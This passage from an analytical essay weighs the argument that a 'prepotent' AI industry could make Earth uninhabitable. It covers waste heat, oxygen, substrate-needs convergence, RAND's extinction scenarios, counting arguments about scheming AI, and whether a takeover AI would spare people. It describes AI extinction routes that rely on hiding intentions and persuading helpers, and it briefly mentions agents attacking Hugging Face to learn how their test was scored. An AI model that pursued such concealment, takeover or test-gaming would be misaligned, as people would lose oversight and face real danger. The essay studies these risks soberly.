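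These temperatures are probably too low because they leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor in warmer air, which traps more heat. Waste heat at 10% of the absorbed sunlight would add about 24 watts per square meter, about as much as six doublings of carbon dioxide would. At the usual estimate of 3 °C per doubling, the total warming would be about 18 °C, compared with 7 °C without feedbacks, though warming may not stay proportional that far outside present conditions.

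More efficient machines would help little. If they did the same work with a tenth of the energy, industry could double 3.3 more times before producing the same heat. That would take about a century at 2.3% annual growth, or a little over three years if industry doubled every year.

Changing the energy source could help more. Nuclear power and fossil fuels release stored energy as heat, whereas most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that panels that absorbed all the light and converted all of it into electricity would add at most 30% as much heat as the power they supplied. Real panels convert only about a quarter of the light, so on pale desert they could add slightly more heat than the electricity they produced, though over dark sea they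 would add almost none.

The Earth's surface area also limits how much solar power can be generated on the ground. Supplying 12,000 terawatts with panels that were 25% efficient would mean covering about half of the Earth's surface, which is far more than all the land. A machine industry that relied on solar panels would take people's farmland long before it overheated the planet, so people might die of starvation rather than heat.

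Yearly doubling is an assumption, and world energy use has never grown nearly that fast. A machine industry might also stop growing, move into space or limit its heat to keep its computers cool. But it would not have to stop at a temperature that suits people, because electronics can keep working in air hot enough to kill a person.

### Why oxygen is harder to use up

The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning fossil fuels consumes roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, or about 0.003% of the total. At that rate, halving the supply would take around 15,000 years.

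However, a large store gives limited protection against exponential growth. If burning grew by 2.3% a year, half the oxygen would be gone in about 260 years, and if it doubled every year, that would take 14 years. These times are similar to those for waste heat. Oxygen is much safer mainly because there isn't enough to burn. Geologists' larger estimates put the world's fossil fuels at around 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would use less than 2% of the oxygen. People would starve if every plant died, but the decay of all the carbon in plants and soils would use less than 1% of the oxygen.

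Whether a side effect can become deadly thus depends on how much of its raw material is available and how fast industry grows. Waste heat from nuclear power could keep growing for much longer than fires could, especially if engineers mastered fusion. But waste heat would fade once the industry stopped, while lost oxygen would take an extremely long time to replace.

### Do many unlikely pathways make one of them likely?

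Each of these dangers seems avoidable on its own, but Critch and Krueger argue that many small risks add up to a large one. The total risk depends on how the dangers are related.

Suppose there are 30 pathways, each with a 2% chance of ending humanity. The chance that at least one occurs is between 2% and 60%, depending on how the pathways are correlated. It is 2% if they are perfectly correlated (either all occur or none does), about 45% if they are independent (1 − 0.98³⁰), and 60% if no two can occur together.

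Treating the pathways as independent seems unrealistic, because the same indifference to people could lie behind many of them. For example, there might be a 5% chance that the system disregards human needs completely, in which case each pathway has a 40% chance of occurring, and otherwise none can occur. Each pathway still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now almost exactly 5%. Doubling the number of pathways would hardly change this, because the total risk depends almost entirely on how likely the system is to disregard human needs.

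The pathways can also make each other worse. Heat ruins harvests, and hungry people are less able to repair their cooling systems. Two changes that people could survive separately might kill them together. A calculation leaves out this risk if it treats each pathway as an all-or-nothing event.

The figures of 30 and 2% are also arbitrary. Someone could divide "poisonous air" into a hundred chemicals and get a much longer list, but each item should get a smaller probability. If 30 independent pathways had a 0.01% chance each, the total would be only 0.3%. Critch and Krueger are right that the overall risk can be much larger than any single risk, but we can't conclude that it is large just because humans have many needs.

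### The substrate needs argument

A more ambitious argument tries to show that machine industry would drift toward creating deadly conditions even if its makers gave it harmless goals. Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has explained it in several online posts, including *The convergent dynamic we missed*. They call the process "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon for chips or carbon compounds for people.

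A self-sufficient AI system would consist of many parts, including programs, chips, robots and power lines. Because parts wear out, the system would have to keep making new ones, and the new ones would sometimes differ from the old. If a difference changed the surroundings in a way that helped produce more parts of the same kind, those parts would become more common. Nobody would have to intend this, and the system might not detect it. Ellen argues that, over time, this process would make conditions on Earth better suited to the parts.

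Landry's main example is temperature. Making chips requires melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, and he says computers run best when they are extremely cold. People need to stay near room temperature throughout their lives. He concludes that the needs of machines and people mostly don't overlap, so a world that suited machines would kill people. He estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

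Selection could work that quickly. Suppose a system replaces its parts every month, and one part in a million belongs to a variant that leaves 1% more copies than others. The variant would make up half of all parts after about 1,390 rounds, or 116 years. But if inspectors removed more than 1% of its copies in each round, it would become rarer. The outcome depends on whether inspectors can remove copies of every harmful variant faster than it spreads, including variants that look harmless.

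*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, divides the argument into nine steps. The most disputed is the fifth, the claim that no system could have enough control to preserve its original goals. The summary illustrates the difficulty by comparing a gas with three bodies in orbit. The movements of individual gas molecules average out, so a rough model predicts the pressure very well. With the three bodies, a tiny error in the model can grow until the prediction is useless. If the world as a whole is more like the orbiting bodies, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee all the effects of its actions.

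One reader objected that small errors needn't accumulate, because people already keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by adding backups and staying well within safe limits. Another suggested that copies of an AI system could keep checking each other's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Defenders of the argument reply that such methods work well for fixed software but may not work for a whole economy whose programs and equipment keep changing. They also point out that inspection removes only the variants it can detect, leaving the rest to spread.

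This reply is a good reason to doubt that inspection would be perfect, but the argument works only if inspection fails badly enough, for long enough, to kill everyone. The summary leaves the proof aside and claims only that the conclusion is plausible. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, makes the much stronger claim that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle. Without the proof, readers should accept at most the weaker claim.

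Another problem with the silicon example is that people have operated furnaces near their homes for thousands of years without heating the whole town to the temperature of the furnace. Machines also work well at temperatures people like, as office computers do. Because machines tolerate such a wide range of conditions, they could share the Earth with people. For selection to favor a deadly environment, that environment would have to be better or cheaper for machines. It might be in some ways, since metal rusts less without oxygen and dumping poisonous waste is usually cheaper than treating it.

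The argument is most convincing when it compares the incentives of human industry with those of an industry made up only of machines. People have some incentive to stop wrecking the environment because they die if they wreck it completely. A machine economy that no longer needed people would lack that incentive, so somebody would have to build in some other restraint and make it last. This difference falls well short of proving that humans would go extinct.

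### Humanity's record of survival

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, through ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions and many plagues. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate the risk from natural causes. If the chance of extinction were p every year, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − p)^200,000. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of survival would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 too.

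A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% per century, a tenth of the figure Critch and Krueger got from Laplace's rule. This is good evidence that humanity is hard to destroy by natural means. But Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues say they cannot guarantee the same for dangers our ancestors never faced. The review *Extinction of the human species* adds that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. Other human species, such as the Neanderthals, died out even though they also had fire, tools and shelter.

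In 2025, RAND published a study on whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer and his team tried to disprove their starting hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

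They concluded that nuclear war probably wouldn't be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions couldn't hit everyone and the fallout wouldn't cover all the usable farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Diseases were more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it infected, and that AI could spread it rapidly around the world. The AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves, or kill them some other way.

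The third scenario was deliberate overheating. The team thought people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth livable. That amount seems too low. By a rough calculation, 300 million tonnes of sulfur hexafluoride, one of the strongest such gases, would trap about 6.6 watts per square meter. That is less than two doublings of carbon dioxide would trap, and it would probably warm the Earth by about 5 °C. Such warming would be terrible, but the poles would still be cool. Larger amounts could do far more damage, and the gas would stay in the air for many centuries.

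According to the team, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late
- the ability to keep going without people once society collapsed

They thought a system without all four would fail. They also thought someone might plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

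The requirement for an objective conflicts with the fragility argument, in which people die as a side effect. Vermeer insists that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This is convincing for nuclear war and disease, where the system would have to pursue the survivors, but less so for greenhouse gases. Electrical equipment already leaks sulfur hexafluoride, with emissions of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. If those emissions doubled every year, they would total 300 million tonnes after 15 years and four times that after 17. Expanding the power grid very quickly without capturing the gas would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended to kill anyone.

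Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI system wouldn't have to hurry once people had lost control, and that genocides have shown how easily those in control can kill a population even with simple technology. If the system is trying to kill people, this criticism is fair and makes the scattered communities in RAND's scenarios look much less secure.

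A system that is indifferent to people has no reason to hunt for survivors, so a community could survive by living somewhere the system's effects never reached, or by maintaining a shelter until conditions improved. Small islands and remote valleys would offer good protection against a disease, but very little against a change in the atmosphere, which mixes globally within a year or two.

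## Whether "most future states are deadly" makes extinction likely

Even if most possible future states of the Earth are deadly, a prepotent system might be unlikely to bring one about. Most ways of putting a car's parts together don't produce a car, but a car factory produces one nearly every time. To get from the share of deadly states to the probability of extinction, we need to know how likely the system is to produce each state.

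A weighting over states is a rule that says how much probability each possible state receives. The word "most" already relies on one, because temperature and oxygen vary continuously and there is no list of possible Earths to count. The conclusion relies on another weighting, which describes what the system would actually do. If m is the share of states that people could survive under the first weighting, and p is the probability that the system leaves the Earth in one of them, then

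p = k × m

where k measures how strongly the system favors survivable states. If k is about 1, a tiny m makes extinction nearly certain. If m is one in ten billion, people have an even chance when k is five billion. That number sounds absurd, but a system could reach it just by not changing the Earth very much.

### Planets and chemical elements

Critch and Krueger expect p to be low because they compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet. The other seven planets in the solar system would each kill an unprotected person within minutes. Gravity, chemistry and distance from the Sun shaped them, and none of these depends on what people need. The comparison is good evidence that such processes seldom produce a habitable planet. It is also a reason not to expect a ruined Earth to recover in time to help anyone. Rock weathering, for instance, removes extra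 carbon dioxide from the air, but takes hundreds of thousands of years.

However, a prepotent system would be altering a planet that is already habitable, so how closely the result resembled a random planet would depend on how much the system altered. Taking the Earth apart for materials would bring it close to a random planet, while covering a tenth of the land with factories would not.

Critch's remark that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element would kill people is more useful, because it starts from the real Earth. It suggests that a large enough change in almost any direction would be fatal, but it leaves out how large the change must be. Doubling the argon in the air, from about 0.9%, would hurt nobody, while replacing most of the oxygen with argon would kill everyone. A system would also need some reason to increase a particular element, or some process that did so as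 a side effect. For example, industry has many reasons to release carbon dioxide but very few to fill the air with argon.

Critch gave the Future of Life Institute another argument, which doesn't depend on random draws. He described the conditions people need as knobs. People who set a knob wrong today can gradually correct it, but if they lose control of the knobs, their mistakes will stay and may get worse. This argument seems better because it requires only that errors accumulate. Critch thinks people who expect to steer a prepotent system safely are confused, though he added that maybe he was the confused one and steering it is easy.

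### A toy model

Suppose survival depends on ten conditions, and people can survive within a tenth of each condition's possible range. If a system set every condition independently and at random across its whole range, the chance that all ten were survivable would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose the Earth starts in the middle of each survivable band, and the system shifts each condition by a random amount of up to d in either direction. The band extends 5% of the range on either side of the middle. If d is larger than 5%, each condition stays survivable with probability 5%/d, and all ten do with probability (5%/d)¹⁰.

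| Largest possible shift, as a share of the range | Chance that one condition stays survivable | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 83% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

In every row, only one in ten billion states is survivable, so they all fit the premise that most states are deadly. Yet people certainly survive in the first two rows and almost certainly die in the last three. Whether they survive depends on how large the changes are compared with the room they have.

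Critch and Krueger's inference doesn't follow as stated, because the premise that most future states are deadly is, on its own, compatible with any outcome. But the argument can work even if the Earth's future isn't completely random, since shifts only twice as large as people can tolerate are enough to make survival very unlikely.

By definition, a prepotent system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has. People have survived humanity's changes so far, so a change of that size can be survivable. The argument therefore depends on the system changing the Earth much more than the definition requires, or by the same amount in ways that are more dangerous to people.

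Survival drops so suddenly partly because the model treats the ten shifts as independent. If a single cause moved all ten together by the same amount, people would have a 50% chance of surviving with a maximum shift of 10%, instead of one in a thousand. The Earth also isn't in the middle of every band, since some humid regions are already fairly close to the limit for heat.

### Why the share depends on how you measure it

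The figure of one tenth is invented, and a real figure would be hard to find. If people can live in temperatures from −20 °C to 40 °C, that 60-degree band is 10% of a range of 600 degrees and 1% of a range of 6,000 degrees, which would stretch from absolute zero to roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface. Physics doesn't determine which range to use. With ten conditions, doubling the total range for each divides the share of survivable states by 1,024.

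The choice of scale matters even if the range has a natural end. Carbon dioxide kills within minutes at about 10% of the air. If we ignore its slower effects at lower levels, people can survive in one tenth of the range from 0 to 100%. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the concentration by ten. The range from 0.01% to 100% has four steps, and people can survive in three of them, so the survivable share is 75%. For ten conditions like this one, the survivable share is one in ten billion on the first scale and about 6% on the logarithmic scale, even though the physical limits are the same.

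Philosophers know this as a problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. The chance that a cube's sides are shorter than 50 centimeters is one in two if all lengths are equally likely, but one in eight if all volumes are equally likely.

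A May 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, uses the example of Bertrand's paradox, which involves a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a random straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if you choose a random distance from the center, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" line has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it gets picked, and the same is true of a random future Earth.

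The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the principle of indifference works if we apply it to causes instead of effects. If X explains Y, we should work out the probabilities for Y from those for X. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, describe his proposal but reject it because they think the principle is invalid in general. If Huemer is right, we should not spread probability evenly over future states of the Earth, because those states are effects of the AI systems people build and the conditions in which the systems operate. We would have to start with probabilities for the systems. Critch and Krueger also describe the danger as a question about the distribution from which a system comes, and that description fits this approach better than their sentence about "most potential future states".

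### What pushes a real system toward safety or away from it

Earth is already habitable, which helps people a great deal. An AI system would change the oxygen level, for example, only if it had a use for doing so or did it by accident. Its activities endanger only the conditions they affect, and these may be few.

The danger to people grows over time as small changes add up. Suppose a system shifts one condition by 0.1% of its range every year. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, the shifts partly cancel out, and the total typically reaches the 5% limit after about 2,500 years. If they all go the same way, the total reaches it after 50 years. Waste heat and many kinds of pollution go the same way for as long as industry grows, so modeling them as random shifts is too optimistic. This is what Critch and Krueger mean when they write that changes would compound.

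A system's dependence on human workers makes early disasters less likely, but it does little to prevent later ones, because the dependence ends once machines can do all the essential work.

Training also matters, because developers don't pick systems at random. They train them on human writing and reward them for doing what people want. In a discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that even if most possible minds are strange and unfriendly, developers are trying to build minds like ours. Another replied that developers grow these systems rather than build them, using a process they don't fully understand, and hope that good behavior reflects good motives.

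The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, takes the second view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal, which stop working when circumstances change. For example, people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food when it was a good guide to nutrition, but it became a poor guide once they invented junk food. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was scored, may be a small example from AI. But the attack did nothing to make the Earth less habitable, so it is better evidence about whether AI will obey people than about whether people will survive.

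A system indifferent to people would still change things for its own reasons rather than at random, and those reasons could lead it toward a deadly state or leave the atmosphere alone. Humans have transformed the Earth with little regard for most other species. They have driven hundreds of known species extinct since 1500, but most of the species alive then still exist. This is some evidence that species can survive a much more powerful one that is indifferent to them. However, people need much the same air, water and temperatures as other animals, which has limited the damage in a way that a machine economy's needs would not.

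### The dispute over counting arguments

Belrose and Pope were criticizing an argument that training might produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had examined this possibility. According to the argument, there seem to be far more goals that could give a system a reason to scheme than goals that would lead it to behave well without scheming, so training might be expected to produce schemers. The fragility argument has the same form, with states of the Earth in place of goals.

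Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. In 2022, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so a network could get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest. Of all the ways to do this, the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. If counting were a good guide, the network would have memorized the 992 answers and learned nothing about addition. But it also did well on problems it hadn't seen.

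Networks can go wrong in the way the count predicts. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get nearly every training example right while doing little better than chance on new examples. Many of these networks were very similar to a good one. Ordinary training still found the good one, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such counting to a common argument for creationism. Creationists point out that only a tiny share of possible proteins would work, and conclude that life couldn't have found them by chance. The arithmetic may be right, but natural selection doesn't pick proteins at random. The comparison is harsh, but it is fair to any version of the fragility argument that relies only on the share of future states that are deadly.

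Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A network's behavior depends on its internal settings, and many different settings can produce the same behavior. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Suppose a network has 20 on-off switches. A rule that fixes 5 of them allows 32,768 settings of the other 15, while a rule that fixes 15 allows only 32 settings of the other 5. If training is more likely to find the more common behaviors, it will favor simple rules such as addition. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalize. It may also predict bad goals, since a simple goal needn't be one that people would like.

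This is a good defense, but it replaces the simple count with a weighting based on how training works. One skeptical reader asked what counting contributes after that. Counting the losing tickets in a lottery gives your chances only because every ticket is equally likely to win.

In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a reader argued that the choice of weighting hardly matters, because friendly goals will have a tiny share under almost any weighting without a lot of very specific added information. The post's writer replied that this was just a counting argument about counting arguments. The writer's example was that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, but evolution keeps producing legs because they are useful.

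The fragility argument therefore depends on what would make a survivable Earth useful to whatever is changing it. Companies now need living workers and customers, and competition between AI developers favors systems that don't obviously hurt people, but these pressures fade if people lose their economic influence. The legs comparison is thus more reassuring about systems that people can still replace than about systems that have become prepotent.

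Another example from the dispute shows that some corrections are easy. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of training games fixed the problem. But somebody had to realize that the correction was needed, and the fragility argument concerns systems that nobody tried to make safe. Developers also can't test a system on the whole Earth before it transforms the planet.

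Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of a counting argument can't justify such a low estimate, because a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against it. They also offer some evidence from how networks learn, but it seems too indirect to support that much confidence. The fragility argument doesn't depend on schemers anyway, since a group of honest programs could ruin the air if none of them had the job of protecting it.

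### Would a powerful system spare people?

People need very little compared with what a prepotent system might control. If it cared about them even slightly, it might leave them enough to live on. The objection is that, although most states of the Earth are deadly, the system would choose one of the others because doing so would use almost none of its resources.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that a superintelligent system completely indifferent to people would use up the things people need. It could burn living things for fuel, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The far greater energy elsewhere in the universe wouldn't protect anybody, because the system could take that as well. It might also kill people to prevent them from building a rival. Soares notes that people keep some horses because they like them,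 but the number of horses fell dramatically once cars made most of them unnecessary.

Some of these gains would be tiny. Soares suggests, from memory, that burning a square meter of living matter yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. If so, burning all living matter would give the system a one-time gain of about ten days' sunlight. A completely indifferent system might still do it, but even a weak reason not to would stop it.

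Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this objection in a reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on honoring gods most people don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI system would care too little about humans to accept such a small loss. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

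Soares answered that he had only been discussing a system with no concern for people. He thinks giving a system even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. A system that cared slightly about something like people might replace them with something it liked better. But he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against every way people might survive, such as aliens paying the system to put people in a zoo.

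Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, extended this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The *Resources for Chapter 5* on its website list several hopes that the book tries to refute, including that AI would keep people as trading partners or leave them alone because the universe is big. A supplement called *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* discusses the hope that AI will like art and therefore keep human artists. It argues that liking something people provide doesn't give an AI a reason to keep them, because the AI could probably get more of that thing in another way. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* similarly argues that even if an AI found people interesting, it could use their matter and energy to make something more interesting.

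This is a strong reply to anyone who expects people to survive by being useful. It is weaker against Christiano, who suggests that a system might care a little about the particular people who already exist, whom nothing else can replace. The reply also assumes that the system tries to satisfy each preference as efficiently as possible. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering no testable theory and not basing its arguments on evidence. That is a fair complaint about their confidence, but those who expect AI to be slightly kind don't have much direct evidence either.

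Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and estimates that about half of the people alive would then die, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it causes extinction |
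|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but about 25% of people would die on average | 5% |

The takeover figures apply if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

Greenblatt agrees with Critch and Krueger that everyone would die if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep people alive. He thinks the deaths would probably be a side effect of industry. But he gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a small reason, such as their own preferences or trade with others who care about people, and about a 20% chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough. Those estimates give people about a 68% chance (85% times 80%) of surviving this danger. The chance that some systems care a lot about people, or don't want to expand quickly, improves the odds slightly.

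He thinks a system could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter, since this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. He also doesn't count people as dead if they agree to become computer simulations of themselves. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only such simulations remained, so his 25% estimate could be too low under a stricter definition of extinction.

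In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader disputed that an AI system with slight concern for humans would spare them. The reader argued that a billionth of everything the system could ever reach might still be a whole galaxy, and that the system might always prefer the galaxy, just as someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount was. He said even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He thought AI systems were reasonably likely to acquire a little of this kind of respect for others by default, without any effort beyond what is commercially useful. Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's version, put the chance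 that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

Greenblatt and Christiano both make an exception for competition, which is especially important here because a prepotent system might be a whole economy of rival firms. A month's delay would make almost no long-run difference to machine industry as a whole. But if the firms double in size every month, one that waits a month for people's sake will be half the size of a rival that didn't, and it may never catch up. Even if every firm were willing to spare people provided the others did too, people could still die because the firms had no way to agree. The fact that sparing people requires little sacrifice is therefore a much better reason for hope if a single system is in charge.

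### The weakest assumption that would be enough

The inference doesn't need all future states to be equally likely. Let c be the probability that a prepotent system, made without any safety work, doesn't hold back for people's sake. Let b be the probability that such a system then destroys something people need in every place where they could survive, for long enough to outlast their shelters. The chance of extinction as a side effect is

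c × b

and extinction is more likely than not if this is above 50%. For example, c and b could both be a little over 71%. Deliberate killing would add to the total.

The share of deadly states affects only b. If the changes are large and nobody corrects them, the narrow range of conditions that people can survive makes b high, as in the lower rows of the toy model. c depends instead on what training produces and on whether competing systems can hold back without falling behind.

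Greenblatt's estimates imply that c is about 30%, so extinction as a side effect would be unlikely even if b were 100%. The reader who gave slight concern a 10–15% chance would put c at 85% or more, which would make extinction likely if b were above about 59%. MIRI's leaders put the overall chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene, partly because they expect c to be very high. Greenblatt's estimates cover any misaligned takeover, so c might be higher for a system that nobody had tried to make safe.

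The inference therefore requires at least the assumption that, without safety work, a prepotent system is more likely than not to push some vital condition past what people can survive, everywhere and for long enough to kill everyone, and to have no mechanism that responds to the harm. This is much more plausible than the assumption that the future Earth will resemble a random planet. But it needs evidence about how AI systems develop and compete, because counting deadly states can't show that a system won't avoid them.

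## How far safety work lowers the risk, and whether to build such a system at all

The last two claims of the human fragility argument are that more and better coordinated safety work lowers the risk from a prepotent system, and that nobody can say by how much. Both concern r(e), which depends on the amount of safety effort e:

r(e) = P(unsurvivable conditions | prepotent deployment, effort e)

The overall danger also depends on q, the chance that anybody deploys a prepotent system in the first place:

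overall risk = q × r(e)

Safety work can lower either q or r. An improved off switch lowers q, because a system that people can stop isn't prepotent. Finding a way to keep machine industry from overheating the planet lowers r.

Unfortunately, the same work might lower r and raise q. Suppose new techniques cut r from 90% to 45%, but the system now looks safe enough to sell, so q rises from 10% to 25%. The overall risk then rises from 9% to about 11%. Critch similarly told the Future of Life Institute that developers can't sell a powerful system until it does what a user wants, so solving that problem means many such systems will enter the economy sooner. Critch and Krueger also warn that techniques that work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

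Their claim that effort lowers the risk is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about r, and even then only if the effort is on the right problem.

### Why nobody can fill in the numbers

Engineers often estimate failure rates by counting failures, but there have been no prepotent systems to count. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, people would need about 300 independent deployments without an extinction, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. They can't run that experiment, because a single failure would mean human extinction. They can test weaker systems, but in those tests they can still step in when something goes wrong, which they couldn't do with a prepotent system.

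Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with meltdowns, which are too rare to count, so they test pumps and valves separately and combine the failure rates using a model of how a reactor's parts affect each other. Nobody has such a model for a prepotent system and the Earth. This is roughly what Critch and Krueger mean when they say there is no rigorous theory of global human safety.

Their account of the risks implies a good deal about what the theory would have to contain, though they don't set this out. It would have to describe the conditions people need, how long they could last without each of them, and which changes are survivable alone but deadly in combination. It would have to predict when a system, or several systems together, will become impossible to stop, even if their behavior hides what they can do. It would also have to predict the systems' effects on air, food and temperature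 over centuries, including the effects of any systems they build. To be useful to a developer, it would have to show how much a given safety measure changes these outcomes.

Physiologists know the limits of the human body well, and climate scientists can predict the warming from a given amount of waste heat. Predictions of what the machines will do are weaker, and precise knowledge of the body and the climate can't make up for that.

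### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Without a theory, people can look at how well organizations have managed other dangerous technologies. Critch and Krueger mention two bodies of research that support opposite conclusions.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems that are both complex (small faults combine in unexpected ways) and tightly coupled (one fault leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening). Adding safety devices doesn't reliably help, because each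 device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

If AI made the whole world economy complex and tightly coupled, Perrow's theory would imply that we should expect catastrophic failures by default. The theory seems to fit a machine economy well, because firms in that economy would react to each other much faster than people could follow.

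Researchers have studied organizations that run hazardous systems at high capacity with very few accidents. Their examples include two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, several nuclear power plants and a large California fire department. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew from this research, such as preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and commitment to resilience. The paper recommends similar habits for AI research, along with public audits and exercises in which outsiders try to make a system fail.

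The record of these organizations is evidence against fatalism, and Perrow's own later work adds some support. In the 1999 edition of his book, he concluded that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved serious management failures and weren't inevitable results of the technology, so better managers might have prevented them.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations can follow all their safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. It compares AI development with the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when people get used to a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it yet. Before *Challenger*, NASA had seen hot gas damage the seals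 on its booster rockets on several flights and had kept flying.

Some successful safety programs began after a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program. The Navy started it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 and has not lost a certified submarine since, but humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction in the same way.

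The reliable organizations can also stop and try again, which people couldn't do with a prepotent system. A carrier can wave off a landing and let the pilot make another attempt, and air traffic controllers can ground every flight, as they did in the United States on September 11, 2001. These organizations also get thousands of chances to practice and notice near misses. Their record is therefore good evidence about AI that people can still stop, but much weaker evidence about prepotent AI, for which Perrow's pessimism seems closer to the truth.

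### How long a safe record would have to last

Critch and Krueger note that the best organizations have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. A prepotent system might have to stay safe for as long as humanity exists. If the chance of disaster is p each year, the chance of avoiding disaster for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

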